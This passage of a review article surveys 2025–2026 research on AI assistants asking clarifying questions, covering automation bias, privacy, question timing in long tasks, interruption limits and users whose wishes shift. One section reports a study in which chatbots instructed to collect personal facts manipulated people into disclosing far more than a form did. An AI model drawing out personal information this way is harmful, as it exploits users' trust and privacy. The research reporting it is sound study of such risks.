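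Clearer instructions about the answer also improved the decision. On half of the problems, the researchers compared the original prompt with one that spelled out what each kind of response must contain. GPT-6 Astra's share of right decisions rose from 92.6% to 94.6%, and to 97.6% when the model also had to give evidence, such as the best option under each possible preference. Claude Sonnet 5's share rose from 85.7% to 90.6% and then to 94.2%. Adding a reminder that the model could intervene made little further difference.

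These puzzles have exact answers, and each preference problem is missing only one comparison. An ordinary request leaves many things open and has no complete list of acceptable outputs. Still, a designer could adapt the evidence step by having the model write the output it would produce after each likely answer. The model would then ask the question only if those outputs differed in a way the user would care about.

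## What answering questions does to the user's checking

Questions can also change what users do after they get the output. Li and colleagues saw no sign that talking to a model had shifted people's preferences, but they warned that it might increase *automation bias*, the tendency to give a computer's output too much weight. They left open whether the risk is greater with generated questions than with user-written prompts. The November 2026 experiment in *Is That Clear?* compared people who answered two questions before seeing an answer with people who answered none. It didn't test user-written prompts.

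### A lock that arrives too late

Each of the 180 participants worked through three of six everyday decisions with an AI assistant. The six were about earbuds for cycling, a smart lock, a night in New York, an apartment in Chicago, a first car and a dinner for six. Half the participants answered two questions for each decision before the assistant replied, and the other half received its reply straight away.

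In the smart-lock case, a neighbour will look after the user's cat for eleven days. The lock must have a keypad, installation must happen within a week, and the neighbour must be able to get in every day. For each requirement, there is a related preference that the user hasn't stated. For the installation, the assistant asks whether the user would rather fit the lock themselves, and deal with the door if it sticks, or pay someone to fit it.

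Suppose the user wants to fit it themselves. The correct answer recommends this and says the job can be finished within five days. The faulty answer also recommends it, but mentions that the mounting bracket takes two weeks to arrive, so the job would miss the one-week deadline.

For each of the 18 matters (three per case), the researchers had language models write four paragraphs, one that met the requirement and one that broke it for each of the two possible preferences. A program assembled answers of about 200 words from these paragraphs, so both groups read the same material. Every participant received one correct answer and two that each contained one fault. The assistant asked about two of the three matters in each case. One fault was in a matter it had asked about, and the other was in the matter it hadn't.

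The requirements stayed on the screen beside the answer, so a careful reader could find a broken requirement by comparing the two. In a pilot with 21 people, however, only six identified a broken requirement, and only one identified a factual error, meaning a statement that contradicted the linked source. The main study therefore used only broken requirements and did not measure how questions affect people's ability to catch factual errors, which seem harder to spot.

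The effects below come from questions that participants liked. The researchers had screened the questions for whether the reply could affect the recommendation. On average, participants rated the usefulness of the first question in each case 7.7 out of 10 and the second 8.0. Most found the questions relevant (91%), and few thought answering them took much extra effort (17%). The experiment didn't include irrelevant questions, which might make users more suspicious of the answer.

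### Less reading and more acceptance

After reading an answer, participants could either mark any of its paragraphs for change and write a request to the assistant, or say they would use the answer as it was.

| Average | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time spent deciding what to change | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| All answers accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
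| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Confidence in using the answer unchanged (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 68.1 |

All these differences are statistically significant, but most of the p-values lie between 0.02 and 0.04, so the experiment is worth repeating. Average reading time fell by 32%, but this figure is inflated because some people in the group without questions read for a very long time. The drop is 23% in an analysis that gives such cases less weight. People opened the linked sources slightly less often after questions, but that difference was not significant.

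The trained questioner in the image experiment saved people time by asking fewer questions, whereas here people saved time by checking less. The reading times also exclude time spent on the questions, so the whole task may not have been shorter.

Asking users questions first raised their acceptance of the model's correct answers by 15 percentage points and of its faulty answers by 13. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 points without questions and 24 with them, so users remained about as good at telling correct answers from faulty ones.

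Whether that is a good exchange depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes and how much they matter. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 answers are faulty and the acceptance rates in the experiment hold. With questions, users would accept about 143 more correct answers without asking for changes (15% of 950), and six or seven more faulty ones (13% of 50). The exchange is then worthwhile only if accepting a faulty answer does less harm than about 22 rounds of correction. That may be true for earbuds but probably not for an apartment lease. The calculation assumes that asking questions doesn't make faults less common.

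### Faults in matters the model had asked about

The extra acceptance of faulty answers depended heavily on where the fault was.

| Answers with a fault | No questions | Fault in the matter not asked about | Fault in a matter asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer accepted unchanged | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Faulty paragraph left unchanged | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Participant's request named the fault | 38% | 37% | 23% |
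| Participant later reported having noticed it | 50% | 43% | 37% |

The last two columns come from the group that answered questions, and they differ significantly in every row except the last. People in this group caught a fault in the matter the assistant hadn't asked about about as often as the group without questions did. They were less likely to object that the bracket would arrive too late when the assistant had asked whether they wanted to fit the lock themselves.

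This result is awkward for systems that choose their questions well, because they ask about the matters that would most affect the output, and people in this experiment were most lenient about those matters.

Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they noticed faults. Participants who were asked no questions named the fault in 38% of faulty answers, compared with 30% for those who were asked questions. When the researchers explained each fault at the end and asked whether participants had noticed it, 50% said yes in the group without questions and 40% in the group with them. Both rates were lower in the group that was asked questions, but a larger study would be needed to establish that questions make people overlook more faults overall.

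People left 24% of the faulty paragraphs unchanged even when they later said they had noticed the problem. Only suspecting that something was wrong seems to have made almost no difference, since people left 90% unchanged in that case and 92% when they had noticed nothing. They reported what they had noticed after reading the explanation, so hindsight may have made some people think they had noticed more than they did.

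### Feeling understood or getting a better answer

People who answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant (5.3 against 4.9 on a 7-point scale) and felt it better understood what mattered to them (5.4 against 4.9). They also felt less need to double-check its answers (5.1 against 5.7). General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly, although 81% of those who answered questions agreed that being asked made them trust the final response more.

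The researchers suggest that a completed exchange makes a matter feel settled. In ordinary conversation, someone who asks a question and then acts on the reply shows that they understood it. A user who says "I'll fit it myself" and then reads a plan for fitting it may feel that the installation is settled, even though the assistant never asked about the deadline. This would explain why people felt less need to check even though they did not trust the assistant more in general, and why they were most lenient about the matters they had discussed.

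Participants may also have accepted more answers because the answers were better. The assistant's paragraph followed the participant's choice on any matter it had asked about. For the other matters, the program picked one of two options at random, which would match a participant's preference half the time. For someone with a preference on all three matters, an answer without questions had a one-in-eight chance of matching them all, compared with one in two for an answer after two questions. Requests for a different option as a matter of taste fell from 19% to 11% of answers. Some of the extra acceptance was therefore justified, especially for correct answers.

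The random choice probably makes this advantage larger than it would be in practice. A real assistant that asks nothing would guess what most people want, which should suit users more often than a random choice. The experiment doesn't show how questions compare with a sensible guess.

A better fit with participants' choices can't directly explain why people were more lenient about the matters they had discussed. Every answer in the group with questions followed two of the participant's choices and picked the third option at random, regardless of where the fault was. These answers therefore fitted equally well overall, yet people accepted 60% of them when the fault was in a discussed matter and 43% when it wasn't. Fit could still have had an indirect effect if people skim a paragraph once they see their own choice in it.

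*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) provides some evidence that a personal touch alone isn't enough. In the study, 407 people set a budget for a fictional flood barrier, first after reading expert advice and again after talking to an assistant that argued against the experts. For some participants, the assistant explained its points with analogies from their work or hobbies. This made no detectable difference to how many people followed the assistant over the experts. However, the result counts only weakly against the better-fit explanation, because the analogies changed only how the assistant presented its arguments, while the lock buyers got a plan that did what they had chosen.

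People may also have read the answer faster because they had already thought about two of the three matters and knew the options. This familiarity would account for some of the time saved, and it may have led people to look for their chosen option and ignore the other requirements. By itself, it doesn't explain why they felt less need to check.

The design can't separate these causes, because the people who answered questions also got outputs that followed their choices. An experiment could separate them by collecting everyone's preferences on a form a week earlier. Both groups would then get outputs that matched their preferences, but the model would ask only one group questions first. Any difference in checking between the groups would come from the exchange itself.

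The setup makes it hard to say how large the effect would be in ordinary use. Participants sent a request that the researchers had written, so the one-week deadline was assigned to them, while the wish to fit the lock was their own. People would probably remember the deadline better if they had set it themselves, and they would have more reason to check if they were actually going to buy the lock. On the other hand, two of every three answers contained a fault, which may have made participants more alert than users who seldom see one.

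### Ways to keep people checking

Users may not learn to check more carefully from experience. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to AI advice over repeated conversations. Participants adjusted to the quality of the advice only when they were told the correct answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. A user gets feedback when a bracket arrives late, but may never find out that they paid too much for earbuds.

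The researchers behind *Is That Clear?* propose three remedies, none of which they tested:

- The interface could show which parts of an answer follow the user's replies, which requirements the system has checked, and which conclusions rest on assumptions. Marking a whole topic as "covered" could make matters worse, because it would encourage the feeling that nothing is left to check.
- The system could check its own output more carefully in the parts that use the user's replies, since users are likely to check those parts less.
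- After the answer, the system could ask the user to compare a particular point with their requirements, such as the delivery date with the deadline.

The extra system check looks most promising because it takes no effort from the user. A program could list the requirements in the original request and have a separate model call find the sentence in the answer that meets each one. In the lock example, it would have to compare "within one week" with "two weeks". The check could still miss faults, particularly if it uses the same model that made the mistake, but broken requirements of this kind are visible in the text.

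Asking users to compare the answer with their requirements is more likely to catch errors that only they would recognize. But it adds another question for users who have already answered several, and they may click to confirm without comparing. This check would make most sense for decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

### Personal facts in the replies

Questions also draw out personal information, a risk that Li and colleagues warned about but didn't measure. Later studies have measured parts of it.

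*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots. Those instructed to collect personal facts obtained far more than ordinary chatbots did. The researchers also showed 50 other people an optional form that promised a more personalised chat in return for personal details. Only 24% of the form group disclosed anything, compared with 93% and 97.5% of the people who talked to the two most successful chatbots.

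The comparison favours the chatbots because the researchers picked the two that had collected the most, and because the form let people decline everything with one click. Even so, people answered 84% and 88% of the personal questions that these two chatbots asked. It seems harder to ignore a question in a conversation than to leave a box empty. This is a reason to use a fixed list when the information is sensitive.

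Most clarifying questions are less intrusive than these, and participants objected mainly to questions that had nothing to do with their request. One person who wanted advice on changing jobs expected questions about skills, but the chatbot asked for a name and an age. Intrusive questions also led some people to give false answers, which protect the user but cause the model to base its output on wrong information. The researchers could confirm that 40 people had given false details, and 33 of them had talked to the two types of chatbot that participants considered riskiest.

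People can also reveal facts that nobody asked for. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) simulated 240 conversations in which a person looked for emotional support. The simulated users had profiles based on a US health survey and instructions to treat personal information as private. Another model tried to infer 21 facts about each user, such as age, education, occupation and use of medication. It could infer between 33% and 41% of each profile from one conversation, and its first guess was right for 76.5% of the facts it inferred. Longer conversations did not expose markedly more.

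A chat about distress will reveal more about someone's health than a few questions about a laptop would. The users were also simulated, and real people may reveal more or less. But the study supports Li and colleagues' concern that a short exchange can reveal much more than the user intended.

A system that chooses its questions by calculation can count this exposure as a cost. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, do this for an assistant that carries out a series of tasks for the same person, such as booking travel and arranging meetings:

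score = usefulness − 0.5 × effort of answering − 0.25 × disclosure risk

The table shows averages for 180 simulated users with ten tasks each.

| Policy | Questions | Usefulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| Ask about everything unknown | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |
| Ask when the expected benefit exceeds the costs | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |

Asking about everything scored worse than asking nothing, mostly because effort lowered the score by about 2 points, while disclosure risk lowered it by only 0.36. The risk penalty had more effect on which questions the system chose. When the researchers removed it from the selection, the system collected more sensitive facts, which raised disclosure risk by 59% but changed usefulness by only 0.007. The researchers set the penalties themselves, so the scores don't show how much real people would mind the effort or the disclosure.

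This method also creates a privacy problem. It values an answer by all the future tasks that could use it, so the assistant may ask about plane seats while the user is booking a hotel. That can save the user questions later, but the assistant has to collect and store a fact the current task doesn't need. The researchers recommend asking only with consent and letting users see, edit and delete the stored information.

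Stored facts can then reach other people. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the recipient of an assistant's message could guess a private fact about the user. For a user with diabetes, for example, an assistant might ask a hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge to store medical supplies. When told to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash stated the private fact outright in fewer than 1% of cases. But another model could infer it in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3% of cases respectively, adjusted for lucky guesses. That model had three guesses on each of five messages per case, so the risk from a single message is lower.

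Huang and colleagues point out that the assistant could ask whether the room has a fridge without mentioning medication. Clarifying questions can often likewise ask what the room must have without asking why the guest needs it.

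## Asking before a long task or during it

Booking a hotel room may take an assistant a dozen steps, and larger jobs can take hundreds. The assistant can ask its questions before the first step or at any later point. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe a model writing a quarterly report. It takes 30 actions to build a table by calendar quarter before it becomes clear that the user meant fiscal quarters, which the company uses for its accounts. A question at the second step would have prevented the wasted work.

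Other gaps appear only once work has begun. Suppose the model opens the sales records and finds two files with conflicting information about refunds. It couldn't have asked about this at the start because it hadn't seen the files. Starting work can also make a question unnecessary, since the records may show which quarters the company uses.

### Two products that ask

Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that searches many sources and writes a report with citations, which can take tens of minutes. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research*, an intermediate model first asks about the user's goals, preferences and limits. An intermediate model then combines the request and the replies into one detailed prompt, and the research model starts work from that prompt. Laban and colleagues' results support this arrangement, since models did better with one complete prompt than with facts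 spread over a conversation.

The version for developers leaves out the first two steps, and its research model "will not ask for additional context". The guide therefore includes sample prompts for both steps, using a request about surfboards. The prompt for asking questions tells the model to gather everything the researcher will need, to be concise, and to do no research itself. It allows a numbered list, so the user may get several questions in one message, whereas GATE asks them one at a time. Answering them together is quicker, but the model can't base any of those questions on the user's answer to an earlier one.

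The rewriting prompt tells the model to keep every detail the user gave. If something essential is missing, the model must mark it as open rather than invent a preference. A surfer who gave no budget would therefore get a report covering boards at every price, which is safe but may be longer than they wanted.

According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may ask clarifying questions before the research begins, and it proposes a research plan that the user can edit. During the research, the user can follow the progress and interrupt at any time to change the focus or the sources. The page mentions questions from ChatGPT only before the research starts. Benson (2025), in *The UX of Deep Research*, reported from personal use that the system usually asked questions at the beginning and never midway. Corrections during the research therefore depend on the user noticing a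 problem, which is hard if the model has chosen between two readings of the request without telling the user.

Anthropic also lets Claude ask questions during a task. Its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building programs around Claude, includes a tool called AskUserQuestion, which Claude can use to ask the user one to four questions, each with two to four options. A developer can add an "Other" choice with room to type. Claude's work pauses until the user replies. If that may take a long time, the developer can have the program shut down and resume later from the saved session.

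Claude asks most often in plan mode, where it explores the existing code and asks questions before it proposes a plan. This lets it skip questions that the code already answers and ask about issues it could only have found by reading the code. However, the helper agents that Claude can start for parts of a job can't use the tool for asking questions, so any question they have can presumably reach the user only through the main agent.

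The toolkit separates clarifying questions from requests for permission, such as permission to delete a file. Both pause the work, but Claude asks clarifying questions to help it choose an action and requests permission for one it has already chosen.

### Giving the missing detail at different times

Gulati and colleagues tested how much the timing of missing information matters by supplying it themselves. They used 84 tasks from which other researchers had removed a detail. At a set point in each run, the program inserted the detail as a user message, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The model couldn't ask anything, so the results don't depend on whether it detected that a detail was missing.

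The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model had needed with the complete request. For comparison, the researchers ran each task with the complete request and with the detail missing throughout. They ran each task three times under each condition and counted it as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. The four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025.

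They expected a late message to help less because more of the work would already depend on a guess:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of actions so far that depended on the missing detail. If four of the first ten actions depended on it, the detail should be worth at most 60% of what it was worth at the start. This bound assumes that actions are irreversible, which is too strict for a draft or a table that the model can rewrite.

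The table shows the share of tasks solved. *Goal* means what to produce, *input* means which data to use, and *rule* means a condition the result must meet. The tool tasks are short jobs such as looking something up in a database, and the programming tasks are repairs to real software.

| Missing detail | Complete request | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
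| Goal, tool tasks | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, tool tasks | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, programming | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, programming | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Rule, programming | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

In the tool tasks, a missing goal mattered most at the beginning. One user wanted data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis", and without further information, all three models chose JSON, a format meant for programs. When the message came 10% of the way through the task, they used the right format from the start. At 50%, two of the three had to discard three to five actions, and at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

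Missing inputs cause less trouble because the model can often find them itself. When a request mentioned "the customer database" without naming the table, models listed the tables and eventually found the right one.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful until about halfway through a task. Their evidence from the tool tasks is weak. When models got the missing detail 30% or 50% of the way through, they solved 36% of the tasks, compared with 33% when they never got it, a difference of about one case in 28. The effect is larger for information about goals, but the fall from 78% to 50% is a difference of only five cases out of 18.

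The paper's abstract also claims that information given after the midpoint leaves a model worse off than never getting it, but the programming results contradict this. On tasks with a missing goal, models solved 71% when the information arrived 90% of the way through, compared with 46% when it never arrived. This probably makes late information look better than it is, because some of these tasks took a model only one action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment. On a third set of tasks, office work on a simulated company platform, models solved no more than 29% even with the complete request, and the timing of a missing goal made no reliable difference.

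The percentages also may not apply to longer tasks. The tool tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so 10% meant after the first or second action. In a task with 300 actions, 10% would mean after 30 actions, and whether a question at that point is still early enough would depend on what those actions were.

A late message can even make the output worse. In one office task, the user wanted a budget report with all figures in thousands. Models that received this instruction halfway through sometimes introduced rounding errors when converting the figures they had already written.

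The researchers also measured what share of the actions taken before the message didn't occur in runs with the complete request. In the office tasks, this share rose from 0% when the message came 10% of the way through the task to 21.7% when it came 90% of the way through. In the tool tasks, it rose from 38.4% to 52.9%. These figures are upper limits on wasted work, because some of the extra actions were searches that gave the model useful information.

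### When models chose to ask

A separate test on seven of the office tasks gave three models 100 sessions each, all with some information missing. The models could ask questions at any point.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Total questions | Average time of first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 89 | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 23 | 50% of the way through | 11% |
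| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0 | – | not reported |

Of the first questions, 72% came between a quarter and half of the way through the task. Judging by the tool tasks, that is too late to ask about a goal but still acceptable for an input. However, the models asked these questions during the office tasks, where the researchers found no reliable effect of timing for goals, so asking sooner may not have helped. The first steps of an office task are often ones the model has to take whatever the user wants, such as opening a browser.

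GPT-5.2 and Claude asked much more often than models did about the single requests in VagueBench, probably because the instructions warned them that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. Gemini received the same warning and never asked. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". That seems unfair because every session was missing a detail, although a model could complete some of the tasks without it. Claude succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 and asked fewer questions, but the two models differ in too many other ways to attribute its success to better questions.

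### A limit on interruptions

Each question during a task also interrupts whatever else the user is doing. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that could interrupt the user only a fixed number of times. It tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, on online shopping and on customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company. The simulated users revealed their preferences only when asked.

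The limit applies only to optional questions. If the company's rules require the assistant to check a customer's identity or get a confirmation, that exchange doesn't count toward it. A message that combines a required question with an optional one does count as an interruption, so the assistant can't avoid the limit by combining them. A separate model classifies the messages, and it agreed with human labels 91% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. Once the assistant reaches the limit, the program blocks further optional questions and the assistant has to continue without them.

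The researchers also measured how much attention each question demands:

attention cost = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

A judging model rates how easy the question is to read (r, from 0 to 20) and how valuable the answer is likely to be (v, from 0 to 10). A question is valuable if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, and the assistant can't find it in the conversation or look it up. Suppose the assistant asks a shopper two questions that are equally easy to read, with r = 18. One is about their shoe size, which only the shopper knows, so v = 9 and the penalty is 1.2. The other is about a price that is on the product page, so v = 1 and the penalty is 2.0.

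To check this measure, two annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. When they had a preference, they found the conversation that scored higher on it more tiring 75% of the time. The number of words in the questions predicted their choice little better than chance, which suggests that pointless questions tire people more than long ones. But the annotators only read the conversations, and people who have to answer the questions may feel differently.

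Without a limit, the assistants asked 2.84 optional questions per task on average and scored 49.4 out of 100. They scored about 14 points lower without asking any questions.

| Most questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Points lost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

Assistants kept 86% to 94% of their score under these limits, as the abstract reports, but much of that score doesn't depend on asking. The last column better shows what is lost under each limit. With a single question, assistants still got about half of the benefit of asking. Questions beyond the third added only 1.8 points per unit of attention cost.

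Telling the assistants to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16%. A method that compared each question's estimated information gain with a threshold didn't reduce it at all. This is evidence against that version of a calculated rule, which measured uncertainty about the user rather than how much asking would improve the result.

### Spending the limit well

A limit on questions doesn't determine which ones the assistant asks, so the researchers added a review step in which the same model checks each optional question before the user sees it. The model can approve the question, replace it with a better one, or block it because the answer is already known or easy to look up. It consults a record that keeps the user's own words separate from facts the assistant has found. Finding a larger shoe in stock, for example, doesn't mean the customer wants to exchange theirs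 for it.

At the same limits, the review reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13%, and the average score fell from 44.7 to 43.9. It removed 20% of the questions with a value of 4 or less but only 5% of those with a value of 8 or more. Without the record, the review made results slightly worse, because the model blocked good and bad questions alike. Such a record is probably most needed in long tasks, where the model may no longer be able to see an early reply.

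Asking fewer questions is not always better. In the shopping tasks, the researchers withheld about seven requirements per customer, and the assistants learned only 31.1% of them even with no limit on questions. Asking too little was the larger problem there. The models also differed greatly in how much they gained from asking. On phone support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

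Question limits worked less well for research. In a test with five models, the simulated user had 2 to 20 clues about something the assistant had to find, and gave one clue per question. Limits of one to eight questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by 15.6% on average and the score by 3.1 points, from 32.7 to 29.6. Someone who asks for a long report may know just as many relevant facts, so a limit of three looks too strict for a product like deep research.

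Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues didn't vary when the model asked its questions, and their measure counts a question in the first minute the same as one in the fortieth. The user is usually still at the screen in the first minute, but later they may be in a meeting, and the work stops until they return.

### Users who misstate, refuse or change their minds

Asking all the questions first also relies on the user giving good answers and still wanting the same thing an hour later. In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when users don't do this. Their benchmark, Drift-Bench++, covers online shopping and customer service for a shop and an airline, with simulated users who differ from the usual cooperative ones in several ways.

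First, the opening request leaves something out, states something false, rests on a wrong assumption or is ambiguous. Second, the user has limited patience, normally ten points. A question uses up two points and a wrong proposal four, so an assistant that asks three questions has enough patience left for only one wrong proposal. Third, the user may change their mind without saying so. They may add, drop or replace a requirement, or want something else entirely. A question can also prompt such a change, for example when someone asked about colour begins to doubt their choice.

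The table shows average scores out of 100 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, once without questions and once with plain questions in the style of GATE.

| Task | No questions, fixed wishes | No questions, changing wishes | Questions, fixed wishes | Questions, changing wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 61.6 | 52.5 | 62.5 | 54.8 |
| Shop service | 73.4 | 49.9 | 86.9 | 67.6 |
| Airline service | 56.9 | 46.6 | 62.5 | 55.3 |

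Every score was lower when the user's wishes could change. In shop service, the score fell by 19 points even when the assistant asked questions. Asking still helped in all three settings, and it helped slightly more when wishes could change. In 82% of the shop conversations with fixed wishes, the assistant learned everything that was still hidden, compared with only 42% when wishes could change.

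In many of the failures, the assistant gave users what they had wanted before they changed their minds. Among failed shop service conversations where the change altered the right answer, 72% ended with a result that would have satisfied the earlier wish. The share was 41% for the airline and 8% for online shopping, where most failures had other causes.

The size of these losses depends on choices the researchers made. The standard user has a 60% chance of changing their mind at the first question or proposal. An assistant that proposes something straight away may therefore fail because it didn't meet a wish the user had never expressed. Real people may change their minds less often, and many would say so when they did. Model judges reviewed 16,596 sessions from a deployed assistant. In 23.7% of the cases on which they agreed, they found some mismatch between what the user said and what the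 user wanted, whether from a badly worded request or a changed wish.

Questions were much less effective with reluctant users. In shop service, the assistant scored 67.6 with the standard user, but 41.3 with users who refused half of its questions and had less patience. It scored 77.3 with users who gave two facts per answer, never refused and had more patience. These users differ in several respects at once, so refusals alone can't explain the differences in score. The differences were smaller in the other two settings. The researchers didn't test the version without questions on reluctant users, so it is unclear whether asking these users questions is better than guessing.

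Questions helped most when the request contained several faults. With four faults in an airline request, the score fell from 46.6 to 6.8 without questions, but only from 55.3 to 46.5 with them. The faults include omissions and vague wording as well as false statements, so these scores don't measure how well questions correct false statements in particular.

The simulated users also gave replies that were true at the time, so the test provides little evidence about people who answer a question wrongly and stick to the answer. In the cabinet-finding study, wrong yes-or-no replies clearly reduced the robot's success.

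Two remedies brought modest improvements. In the first, the assistant kept a list of what the user wanted, what was still open and what later remarks had overruled. This raised scores by 1.5 to 2.4 points over plain questions, close to the variation between runs. In the second, the assistant also checked its proposal against the list before submitting the proposal, which brought the shop service score to 71.6. BED-LLM, which calculates the information gain of each question, improved on plain questions by 1 to 4 points. None of these methods came near 86.9, the shop service score for plain questions when the user's wishes stayed fixed.

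### What this means for asking everything first

None of these studies compared asking all the questions first with spreading the same questions over a task. Still, they support asking about the desired result before the work begins, including its purpose, format and intended reader. For the quarterly report, the model would also ask which kind of quarter the user means if the records don't show it. The user is still present at that point, and the model has no work to redo.

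A model can gather some information before it asks its first questions. Reading files or checking a shop's stock doesn't commit it to anything, so the questions can still come early. Plan mode in Anthropic's toolkit works this way, and deep research could do the same by running a few searches before it asks. Checking first also helps the model catch false statements. If it looks up an order, for example, it can see that the number the customer gave belongs to someone else. A model that asks only about missing information would accept the wrong number, and so would a model following the laptop prompt in the first section, which includes an instruction to skip anything the customer has already settled.

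If the model is limited to three questions, it would make sense to ask two at the start and save the third to settle a conflict that appears in the data or return to something the user refused to answer. When the user may be away, the model could write down its assumption and continue with work that doesn't depend on it. It should stop and wait only if a wrong guess would be hard to reverse.

Just before any step that is hard to undo, such as a payment or an exchange, the model should also check that the user's early answers still hold. It can show a short list of the preferences it will act on, so the user can correct any that have changed. Because this interrupts the user again, the list should contain only the few points that decide the outcome.

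For short tasks, asking all the questions first is still a good design. A laptop recommendation appears within a minute of the buyer's last reply, so the buyer has little time to change their mind and can ask again if they do.
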